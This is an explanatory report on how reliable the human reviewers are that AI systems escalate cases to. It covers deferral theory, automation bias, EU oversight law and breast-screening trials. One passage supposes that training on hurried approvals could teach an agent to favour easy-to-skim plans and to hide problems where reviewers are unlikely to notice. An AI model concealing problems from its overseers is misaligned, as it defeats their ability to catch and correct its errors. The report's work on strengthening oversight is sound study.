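# Testing the reliability of the people an AI system escalates to

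## What it means for an AI system to fall back on a person

Escalation means that an AI system hands a case, an approval or the controls to a person. Designers use it where a system can do most of a job alone but not all of it. Medical imaging software, social network filters, cars that drive themselves on motorways and AI agents (programs built on language models that carry out tasks with other software) can all handle routine cases and pass on the rest. This report calls anyone who receives an escalation a reviewer, including dermatologists, moderators, drivers and engineers.

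Escalating to a person is attractive because it seems to protect against the AI system's mistakes. Escalated cases are rarely easy, though, and the amount of protection depends on the share of them that the reviewer resolves correctly, called the fallback accuracy and written a_h.

### Forms of escalation

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, can estimate the uncertainty of each answer and defer the cases where it is high to a person. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* describes a simulation of this. The classifier was right on 92.4% of all images. When the most uncertain 10% were referred to a dermatologist, its accuracy on the rest rose to 95.1%, and when 20% were referred, it rose to 98.2%. These figures cover only the images the classifier kept, so they don't measure how well a dermatologist would do on the referred ones.

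An AI agent escalates by asking permission. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the software interrupts the agent, sends the decision to someone with more authority and keeps the agent suspended until that person answers. For example, if a plan's risk exceeds a set threshold, the approver gets a summary of the plan and accepts or rejects it. Other designs do not always wait for an answer. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) has a full escalation for an agent with too little evidence or authority, but it also has a lighter question with a default answer. If a customer has two open orders and mentions cancelling only one, the agent can put the options to a colleague. If nobody replies within the time window, the default applies, even if the colleague never saw the question.

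When a partly automated car hands back the controls, the person's resumption of control is called a takeover. The industry standard SAE J3016 sorts driving automation into levels, and a European glossary entry, FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), gives the standard's definition of the person a Level 3 system needs. (DDT stands for "dynamic driving task", the work of driving.) That person must be qualified and able to drive, and receptive both to requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. Unlike Levels 4 and 5, Level 3 assumes that such a person is available.

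In content moderation, software decides whether to take down a post or leave it up, and a moderator gives the decision a second review if the software marked the case as doubtful or the user appealed. The affected person starts an appeal, which is unusual among escalations. The moderator also reviews a decision already in effect, while the dermatologist may have no earlier decision to work from.

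An override differs from a fallback in that a person goes against a machine's warning or recommendation when the machine has not signaled for help. A doctor who prescribes a drug despite an automated alert is overriding. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, covers both events (in the copy hosted by MarkLines). It lets the driver override the system at any time, and it separately sets requirements for handovers that the system starts, including the ability to come to a stop if the driver does not respond. The system chooses when to start a handover and signals that something is wrong, whereas a person who overrides has to notice the problem without help, often when the machine's output indicates confidence. Skill at one may not carry over to the other, so a count of good and bad overrides is weak evidence about fallback accuracy.

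### What the theory assumes about the reviewer

Two bodies of machine-learning research address when a model should not answer a case itself. The older one is called selective prediction, rejection learning or learning to reject, and researchers usually trace it to C. K. Chow's 1957 and 1970 work on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Designers let the model abstain and ask how accurate it becomes on the cases it still answers. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) points out that this objective leaves out how well anyone handles the cases the model gives up.

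Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, a paper that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, put the reviewer into the objective and called the result learning to defer. The change is a single term. Let s be 1 when the model passes a case on and 0 when it answers, and let L stand for the loss, the penalty for a wrong or poor answer. Training then minimises the sum, over all cases, of one of these:

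- selective prediction: (1 − s) · L(machine) + s · γ, where γ is a fixed charge for abstaining
- learning to defer: (1 − s) · L(machine) + s · L(person)

Madras and colleagues proved that the two objectives are equivalent if the person's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for an oracle. Selective prediction therefore suits a reviewer who is equally good at everything. Their counterexample is a melanoma detector that does badly on the rare form without pigment. The model should answer those cases itself if the doctor is even worse at them, even though its uncertainty would otherwise be a reason to call the doctor.

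Madras and colleagues, who introduced learning to defer, treated the decision-maker as "a fixed, unknown black-box". *Who Should Predict?* (2023) likewise models the human as a fixed predictor, whose answers on past cases appear alongside the true ones in the training data, though it allows a cap on deferrals because people's time is limited. In the founding experiments, Madras and colleagues used a second classifier with extra information as the decision-maker instead of a person. In one test they made it unreliable by flipping its answers, with 30% probability, for a subgroup such as younger defendants. It was then less accurate overall than the model, but the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone, because the model learned to defer less on that subgroup. A mediocre reviewer can therefore still improve the results, provided that the designers know where the reviewer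 is weak and that the weakness doesn't change.

### The reliability formula

Coverage, written c, is the share of cases the AI system settles without a person. If a is the machine's accuracy on the cases it keeps, the reliability R of the whole system is

R = c · a + (1 − c) · a_h

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form in a method for qualifying AI agents for deployment. The formula is a weighted average.

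Suppose an AI system decides 80% of its cases itself and gets 97% of those right. Out of 1,000 cases, it decides 800, makes 24 mistakes, and sends the other 200 to reviewers. The results on those 200 depend on the reviewers, whose accuracy should be compared with the accuracy the system would have had on the same cases. Suppose that would have been 75%.

| Who settles the 200 hard cases | Accuracy on them | Mistakes on them | Mistakes in all 1,000 | R |
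|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reviewers | 95% | 10 | 34 | 96.6% |
| The machine | 75% | 50 | 74 | 92.6% |
| Weak reviewers | 70% | 60 | 84 | 91.6% |

With the weak reviewers, the organisation pays for 200 human decisions and gets ten more mistakes than it would have with no reviewers. Anyone who watched only the machine's own record would miss this, because it is 97% in every row.

The general rule follows by subtraction. If the machine's accuracy on the escalated cases would have been b, escalation changes reliability by (1 − c) · (a_h − b): a gain of four percentage points for the strong reviewers here, a loss of one for the weak. The reviewers do not have to beat the machine's overall accuracy. They have to beat its accuracy on the cases it handed over, which is a lower bar, though not always a low one. (The formula counts every mistake alike. Where some mistakes are far worse than others,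 an organisation might sensibly accept a lower R to avoid them.)

### The selection effect

Reviewers' accuracy in their ordinary work can be a poor estimate of a_h because of a selection effect: escalated cases differ from the average case. Whatever leads an AI system to escalate a case often makes it hard for people too.

A classifier can be far less accurate on the cases it defers than on those it keeps. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) used about 150,000 wildlife-camera photographs from the Serengeti, which had to be sorted into those with animals and those without. The deferral model deferred 1,297 of them. The classifier was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and would have been right on 57.7% of those it deferred, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

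*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) calculates a joint result for an AI and the experts it defers to. The experts checked statements against non-disclosure agreements, on examples the AI had got wrong, and scored 34.2% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false ones. The paper assumes this score would hold for all the deferred examples, 11.3% of the data, and gets 88.7% × 100% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%. This is the reliability formula with a perfect deferral rule, under which the AI keeps only what it gets right. It makes escalation look better than it would in practice, because b is zero and any correct answer from a person is a gain. A real rule also defers cases the AI would have got right. The low human score is uncertain too, because the paper found signs that some of the "correct" labels on these hard examples were doubtful.

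The selection effect can also favour the reviewer. Learning to defer tries to achieve this by sending people the cases they are good at. The Serengeti model leaned towards deferring empty images because people tended to make their mistakes on images with animals. Either way, a_h depends on both the reviewer and the deferral rule. Chatrath and colleagues make the same point about their formula, noting that changing the escalation threshold changes which cases reach the reviewer and may also change a_h.

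A person's accuracy may change even when the individual cases are no harder. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, gave 226 online participants 150 galaxy images each, all of a kind that a learning-to-defer system had passed to humans, and asked whether each galaxy was smooth. The images came from the same two pools for everyone, and only the mix differed. Participants who saw an even mix were right on 72% of the smooth galaxies, compared with 62% for those whose queue was 90% smooth. The researchers tentatively suspect that people expected a balanced set and began to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were lay people who got no feedback on their answers, so the size of the effect may not transfer to professionals, but the result is a problem for any theory that treats the human as a fixed predictor.

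### Hits, false alarms and automation bias

Fallback accuracy merges two kinds of mistake that an overseer would usually want to keep apart. The hit rate is the share of bad cases a reviewer stops. The false alarm rate is the share of good cases a reviewer wrongly stops. If a fraction p of the escalated cases is bad, then

a_h = p · (hit rate) + (1 − p) · (1 − false alarm rate)

Accuracy alone can rank a reviewer who approves everything above one who catches most dangerous requests. If an AI agent makes 100 requests and five are dangerous, a reviewer who approves them all is right 95 times, but has a hit rate of zero because they stop none of the dangerous ones. A stricter reviewer who stops four of the five dangerous requests, and ten harmless ones by mistake, is right only 89 times.

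Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured it in 259 clinicians. The clinicians read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and chose treatments, first without AI. Then some saw all of a model's predictions, while others saw a version that withheld the wrong ones and a few right ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to them. The results below cover the medical conditions on which the model was mostly wrong. A hit means treating a condition the patient had, and a false alarm means treating one the patient did not have.

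| | Accuracy | Hit rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 69% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 59% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 58% | 41% |

The fall from 62% to 50% shows automation bias, since clinicians did worse with a bad prediction than with none. The bottom row is more surprising, because simulations of selective prediction assume that a person told of an abstention decides as though no AI were involved. The false alarm rate did return to its old level, but the hit rate stayed 11 points down, so patients went without treatment they needed. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took an abstention as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had first confirmed in writing that it did not mean this. The drop was concentrated among clinicians who had not used such tools before. These results come from an online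 survey rather than a hospital. The drop in the hit rate was statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy between the top and bottom rows was not.

### What reliability includes besides accuracy

Even a reliable reviewer can't help an AI system if they aren't available when it needs them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. The robotaxi company Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person first. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in requests created a backlog that slowed responses and added to congestion. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services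 and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo had designed the checks for a smaller fleet, and a single event made many cars need a person at once. Most theory ignores the problem of availability. *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) notes that the classical formulations assume a fixed set of experts, whereas doctors, for example, may be reachable only at certain times.

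The person's speed also matters. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) distinguishes the time a person takes to acknowledge a handover from the time they take to gain competent control. Someone can click on an alert within seconds and still need minutes to understand the situation. The paper also counts what the agent does during the delay.

Consistency is whether the same reviewer performs equally well from one hour to the next. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. The false alarm rate therefore rose from about 17% to about 28%, a change that a single average would hide.

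Last, the reviewer needs the authority to act in time to affect the decision. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists approval prompts that arrive after the meaningful decision among the ways human involvement fails, along with prompts that are too frequent or too technical. Authority can also exist only formally. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* argues that if approvals are a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its configuration indicates, and that signs of this can be found in how long approvers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals.

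## Three views of the human fallback

There are three main views of how much protection a human fallback gives. Many lawmakers and technology companies treat the person as a real safeguard. Critics of automation reply that this safeguard often offers little protection in practice, and that organisations take fewer precautions elsewhere because they trust it. Other researchers, including some who build AI systems, treat the reviewer as one component of the system and want to know the reviewer's error rate before anyone relies on it.

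### The person as a real safeguard

An AI system will eventually meet a case its designers did not foresee, and a person may understand the case from context the system lacks. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of software that assesses welfare claims. The software may receive income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, or the applicant's hardship may not appear in any document. In either case, an official can phone the applicant and ask.

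Better testing of AI agents doesn't remove the need for a human fallback. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) criticise how companies now practise human oversight, but they also explain why agents need it. Developers build agents to work flexibly in many settings, so nobody can list, let alone test, every sequence of actions an agent might take. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it runs.

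A person can also refuse to let a system continue. A faulty system may repeat one error thousands of times, and someone with the authority to stop it can limit the damage. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the OECD's 2019 AI Principles present oversight as a protection against misuse too. People can also answer for their decisions. An official can explain a decision to the applicant, defend it in court and lose their job over it.

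These arguments have persuaded lawmakers in several places. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard that every regime relies on. Its examples include the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and the handling of exceptions in the Indian court judgment on Aadhaar (the national biometric identity scheme).

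The EU's AI Act turns the same reasoning into duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit scoring and AI inside medical devices. Article 14, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, requires high-risk systems to have a design that lets people oversee them effectively while they run. The companies that provide the systems must enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
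- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

The oversight measures have to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Where software identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum authorities. Under Article 26, in the European Commission's edition, organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisations must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

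Neither article requires overseers to reach a measured level of reliability. An organisation could show that its reviewers had training, authority and a stop button without finding out how many bad outputs they catch. A defender of the Act might answer that a regulator or a court could read a demand for evidence into the open terms "effectively overseen" and "necessary competence". That is possible, but nobody will be able to try it for some time.

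The duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, listed in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also relaxed a separate, general duty on staff training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures that support such understanding.

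Microsoft takes a similar position on its own models in its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and that Microsoft intends it to guide model development from 2027. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) connects it to growing concern across the industry. Under the rules described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must let people shut it down and must abandon a task it could finish only by getting round a restriction. These rules make a person's refusal effective, but only if the person notices that there is something to refuse.

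People who hold this view know that nobody can check everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes three positions for the overseer. A person in the loop approves each decision, which gives the most control but turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high. A person on the loop monitors the system and steps in when there are exceptions, which is more efficient but relies on vigilance, which fades. A person over the loop sets goals and reviews overall results, which works at any scale but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining the three according to the stakes, for example by requiring individual approval only above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

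### The safeguard that exists only on paper

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, set out the classic objection in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an article about people who supervise automatic control systems. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of the remaining tasks. Because the machine does the routine work, the operator gets less practice and knows less about the current state of the process. The machine then hands over at a difficult moment, when the operator most needs skill and knowledge.

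Bainbridge's second point, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, is that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". An organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator can't verify in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

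If she is right, the terms of the reliability formula are linked. Fallback accuracy may fall as coverage rises, because reviewers get fewer and harder cases and less practice. But "impossible" is too strong for some work. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it, and a reviewer may have information that the computer lacks. For example, someone who couldn't calculate the right dose of a drug may still know that the patient is allergic to it.

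Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the human operator nearest to an automated system's failure absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice disrupted the airspeed readings, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had too little training in handling such a failure without automation, did not recognise a stall. A verdict of "pilot error" would be accurate but would leave out the decisions that put the pilots in that position. Blaming a single reviewer in the same way gives an organisation no reason to ask how other reviewers would have done.

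Ben Green's 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* applied this kind of criticism to the law. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. The evidence suggested that people could not do what the policies expected of them, and the policies still made it easier for governments to justify faulty or controversial algorithms. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and give empirical evidence that its planned oversight works. He also proposed that the public should be able to review this justification before the agency goes ahead.

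The second flaw Green describes is more serious, because it means a weak safeguard can be worse than none. Suppose an organisation believes its reviewers stop 90% of bad decisions, so it accepts a program that gets 10% of decisions wrong, expecting errors in 1% of final decisions. If the reviewers actually stop 40%, the final error rate is 6%. Without reviewers, the organisation might never have accepted the program. The EDPS similarly says that organisations may put off proper testing because they assume human checks will find the defects.

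The fallback also depends on the system alerting the human. The EDPS warns that a system may not hand over control even when it registers high uncertainty, if nobody built in a way to do so. Some failures produce no uncertainty. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, so it had no basis for alerting the driver, and the crash was fatal.

Several of the EDPS's other cases involve reviewers who had formal authority but could not use it. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, staff were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients. But performance targets rewarded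 the number of notices issued, and many staff sent them without proper review.

Cases like these became well known because they went wrong, so they show how oversight fails but not how often. An experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre, which the EDPS also cites, is better evidence. It involved 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, some from a system without that design, and some received none. The professionals could overrule the system, but they were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

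Agreement rates are harder to interpret. Auditors of VioGén, a Spanish program that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers' oversight would be perfect if the other 5% were exactly the cases the program got wrong, but nearly worthless if their departures had nothing to do with its errors. Telling which is true requires comparing the program's recommendations and the officers' decisions with the correct answers.

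### How oversight might degrade the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues update Bainbridge's argument for AI agents and summarise it as "oversight degrades the overseer". The person who supervises an agent is usually also its user, trying to get a job done while judging whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It keeps asking for approval, and people stop looking closely at what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the expertise they need to spot a mistake.

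AI training extends the argument in a way Bainbridge could not have anticipated. Developers train many AI systems on human feedback, including approvals. A tired person may approve a plan because it sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developers count that approval as a success, training can push the system towards such plans, making careful review even less likely. An agent that learns which failures people overlook might also conceal problems where people are unlikely to notice them.

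The support for these steps is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Their evidence for a lasting loss of ability includes people's own accounts and a study of brain activity during essay writing, a task quite different from supervising an agent. They present the training loop as a possibility and report no cases of it.

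They also answer three objections:

- People will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
- Better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but people rarely read them closely, and an explanation can be wrong or can increase misplaced trust. Nor can an interface fix a workload that is too heavy.
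- Better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that current laws and safety frameworks require oversight anyway. The second half of this reply is weak, since a legal requirement doesn't show that oversight works. The first half has more force, and so does their point that training on human ratings is only as good as the people who give them.

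The EDPS and Mitchell and colleagues both want to repair human oversight, not abandon it. Many of their proposals overlap.

| Problem | EDPS | Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers follow the machine's answer | They judge first, before seeing it; a second person judges in parallel | They record their own view first, or choose whether to see the machine's |
| Fatigue | Enough time for each case; healthy hours and stable contracts | Breaks, rotation and shifts; related actions grouped into one review |
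| Errors are too rare to hold attention | Simulated anomalies with feedback | Planted errors, with a break or retraining after a miss |
| Skills fade | Training that includes examples of system failures | Regular work without AI |
| Pressure to approve | No penalty for an override | No output targets; no reviewers who gain from an approval |
| Some risks are too great to leave to a reviewer | Public evaluation and approval before deployment; bans on unlawful systems | Limits on what an agent may do without approval |

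The bottom row shows a difference in emphasis. Mitchell and colleagues write mainly for the companies that build and use agents, and most of their measures would make the reviewer better at the job. The EDPS, like Green, also wants someone to ask whether the system should exist. It borrows legal scholar Johann Laux's idea of "institutionalised distrust", which means designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be mistaken or biased. Overseers would serve limited terms, decide in groups and be open to challenge in court. Organisations would test their oversight and publish the results.

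Neither work tests its set of remedies, and some of them could conflict. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They also note that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure of oversight can lose its value once people try to improve their score.

### The person as a component with an error rate

The component view treats a human reviewer like a backup sensor on an aircraft and holds that we should know how often the reviewer fails. That failure rate should determine whether to keep the reviewer, provide more support or use a machine check instead. Learning to defer already takes a similar approach by comparing the person's expected loss with the machine's on each case.

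In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the total was 84 mistakes with the weak reviewers and 74 without them. If more time per case raised those reviewers' accuracy on the 200 hard cases from 70% to 80%, the total would fall to 64, and they would be worth keeping. If a second program got 85% of the same hard cases right, the total would be 54, and the organisation would have a reason to use that program instead. The organisation might also find that the reviewers beat both programs on one kind of case, and send them only those cases.

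There is more to measure than overall accuracy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends recording whether reviewers detect problems, how well they intervene, how long they take, how much mental effort the work requires and whether the system recovers. It rejects the mere presence of an approval button as evidence. The reviewer's position also limits what measurement can find. Even a careful user who approves an agent's general plan can't catch an error in the details of a later command, because the plan doesn't contain those details.

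Some critics of current oversight also support measuring it. The EDPS calls for standard ways to assess how well overseers detect and correct errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that don't rise when the agent's actions become more complex. These signs are indirect, because a fast reviewer may be inattentive or an expert. They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output, which gives more direct evidence because a reviewer who approves one has definitely missed it. This is called a seeded case, a test with a known answer placed unannounced in a reviewer's ordinary work.

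An organisation can also combine a human reviewer with a machine check, but the benefit depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose either can block a request, and the check misses 20% of dangerous requests while the reviewer misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of dangerous requests. If the reviewer misses everything the check misses, 20% still get through and the reviewer adds no protection. However, unrelated mistakes produce more false alarms than shared ones. If each wrongly blocks 10% of harmless requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they block 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

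The AI Act's rule that two people must separately confirm a biometric match depends on the same arithmetic. A second person who knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match may add little. The EDPS therefore distinguishes a sequential check, in which one person reviews the other's decision, from a parallel check, in which neither knows what the other decided. The parallel check requires a full second assessment, but the first person's decision doesn't influence it.

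The comparison with a sensor is limited because a reviewer's error rate can change with the time of day or the mix of cases, so a single figure may soon be out of date. Defenders of human judgement can also object that a test contains only the failures someone thought to include. If reviewers are useful mainly because they notice problems nobody foresaw, a poor score on planted errors may understate their value. That is a fair objection to relying on one test, but it doesn't establish that reviewers do notice unforeseen problems, which would also need checking.

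### Accountability and accuracy

Another reply to the component view is that accuracy is not the only reason to involve a person. Someone who has been refused a loan by a bank, or arrested by the police after a biometric match, may want a person to listen to their objection, give reasons and take responsibility. They may have a right to this even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Replacing reviewers who are right 80% of the time with a program that is right 85% of the time would prevent five errors in every hundred cases, but it could also leave people with nobody to argue with.

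Accuracy isn't always well defined, either. Scoring a reviewer requires a reference standard, the answer treated as correct, and in some work people reasonably disagree about that answer. The EDPS gives the example of toxic language, which communities judge differently. In such cases, a decision's authority may come more from a fair procedure and a decision-maker whom people can challenge than from matching a reference standard.

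This argument is strongest where a decision affects someone's rights. It is much weaker when a car hands control to its driver, or an agent requests permission to delete a database, because the people at risk mainly want the right action in time. The EDPS makes a similar distinction between purely technical systems and those that allocate welfare, set the price of credit or assist the police.

Even in those areas, measurement is still needed alongside accountability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists, as one condition for real control, that the system's behaviour should respond to the human's reasons. A reviewer who approves everything supplies no reasons for it to respond to. By Elish's argument, holding people responsible for errors they had no realistic chance of noticing makes them scapegoats. So anyone who defends a reviewer on grounds of accountability also has to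 show that the reviewer had the time, information and authority to decide differently.

An organisation can separate the two jobs, for example by using a machine check to catch errors and a named official to hear objections and reverse decisions. Accountability is then a good reason to employ the official, but not evidence that the official catches errors.

### The facts on which the views divide

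The disagreement over accountability is partly about values, and no experiment will settle it. Much of the rest turns on questions of fact:

- How accurate are people on the cases that machines find hard? Bainbridge's argument predicts that any advantage over the machine will shrink as automation takes away practice.
- Are overrides sound? The AI Act protects the power to override, but each override of a correct decision adds an error. Their value depends on the balance between corrections and new mistakes.
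- Does the reviewer's judgement remain independent after seeing the machine's answer? The economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, who tested radiologists, concluded that most cases should go to either the person or the AI, and few to a person with AI assistance.
- Can people act fast enough? A stop button is useful only if the person can understand the situation before the harm occurs.
- How long can reviewers keep up their performance? Mitchell and colleagues expect it to decline with volume and long reliance, and Anthropic has run an experiment on permission prompts that bears on this.
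- Can a test predict how reviewers will perform in the field? People may try harder when they know someone is scoring them, and a short test may miss the effects of a long shift. If test scores don't carry over to ordinary work, the component view loses its main tool, and an organisation can learn a reviewer's error rate only after deployment, when the errors are real.

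## How accurate people are on the cases machines find hard

Escalation helps only if reviewers are more accurate than the machine on the cases it hands over. In medical screening, researchers have found that they often are. But in an experiment with difficult questions from many fields, people did worse than the machine even on the questions where its confidence was lowest. The result depends largely on whether people and machines make the same mistakes.

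### CoDoC: learning when to ask a clinician

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, mostly from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, tested a program called CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; final version in *Nature Medicine*, 2023). For each scan, CoDoC decides whether to use an existing diagnostic AI's answer or ask a clinician. It never processes the scan itself. It learns from three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, from 0 (certain there is no disease) to 1 (certain there is); the clinician's opinion; and whether the patient had the disease (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*).

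The program uses these records as follows:

1. It divides the past cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician thought so.
2. For each group, it estimates how common each confidence score is. It smooths the estimates so that a few odd cases can't sway them.
3. It combines the estimates into an "advantage function", which gives the clinician's advantage over the AI at each score. The user sets how much a caught cancer counts against a false alarm.
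4. It defers new cases whose scores fall where the clinician has the advantage, typically a band in the middle of the range.

The researchers ran CoDoC on the records of 25,856 women who had breast screening in England, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle a disagreement.

| | Cancers caught | Healthy women cleared |
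|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Standard double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to catch more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to give fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

With the last setting, CoDoC needed 0.7 human readings per case instead of 2.1, and 41 women per 1,000, instead of 48, would have had to return for more tests. Although CoDoC had no information about age, it also deferred more scans from women over 70, a group in which the AI gave more false alarms than the readers did.

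The gain over the AI alone must come from the deferred scans, because CoDoC uses the AI's answer on the rest. The readers therefore did better than the AI on the deferred scans, but the combined figures don't show how accurate the readers were on them.

However, these were simulations, in which CoDoC retrieved opinions the readers had given years earlier during ordinary screening. In a live system, the readers would get a queue of difficult scans and know that the AI had passed them on. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues and the treatment experiment by Jabbour and colleagues showed that both things can change people's answers.

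CoDoC did not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also tried it with five commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using records of 23,954 people in Dhaka. All five systems were more accurate than the radiologists. Deferring to the radiologists still improved three of them, raising the share of healthy people they cleared by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but it did not improve the two strongest. To find out whether a better rule would have helped those two, the researchers allowed CoDoC to defer on up to ten separate bands of scores and trained it on the same cases they used to test it. Even with these advantages, the results hardly improved, which means that no rule based on those two systems' confidence scores could have helped them much by deferring to the radiologists.

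### MASAI: AI decides how many radiologists read a scan

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a related idea on patients as they came in for screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*.

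| | With AI support | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper, and the others come from Gommers and colleagues. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that the radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support.

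Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, after a scan that seemed normal. They are the best available measure of what screening missed. There were 82 with AI support and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (rate ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). But the trial's main aim was to show that AI support was no more than 20% worse, and it met that aim. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant.

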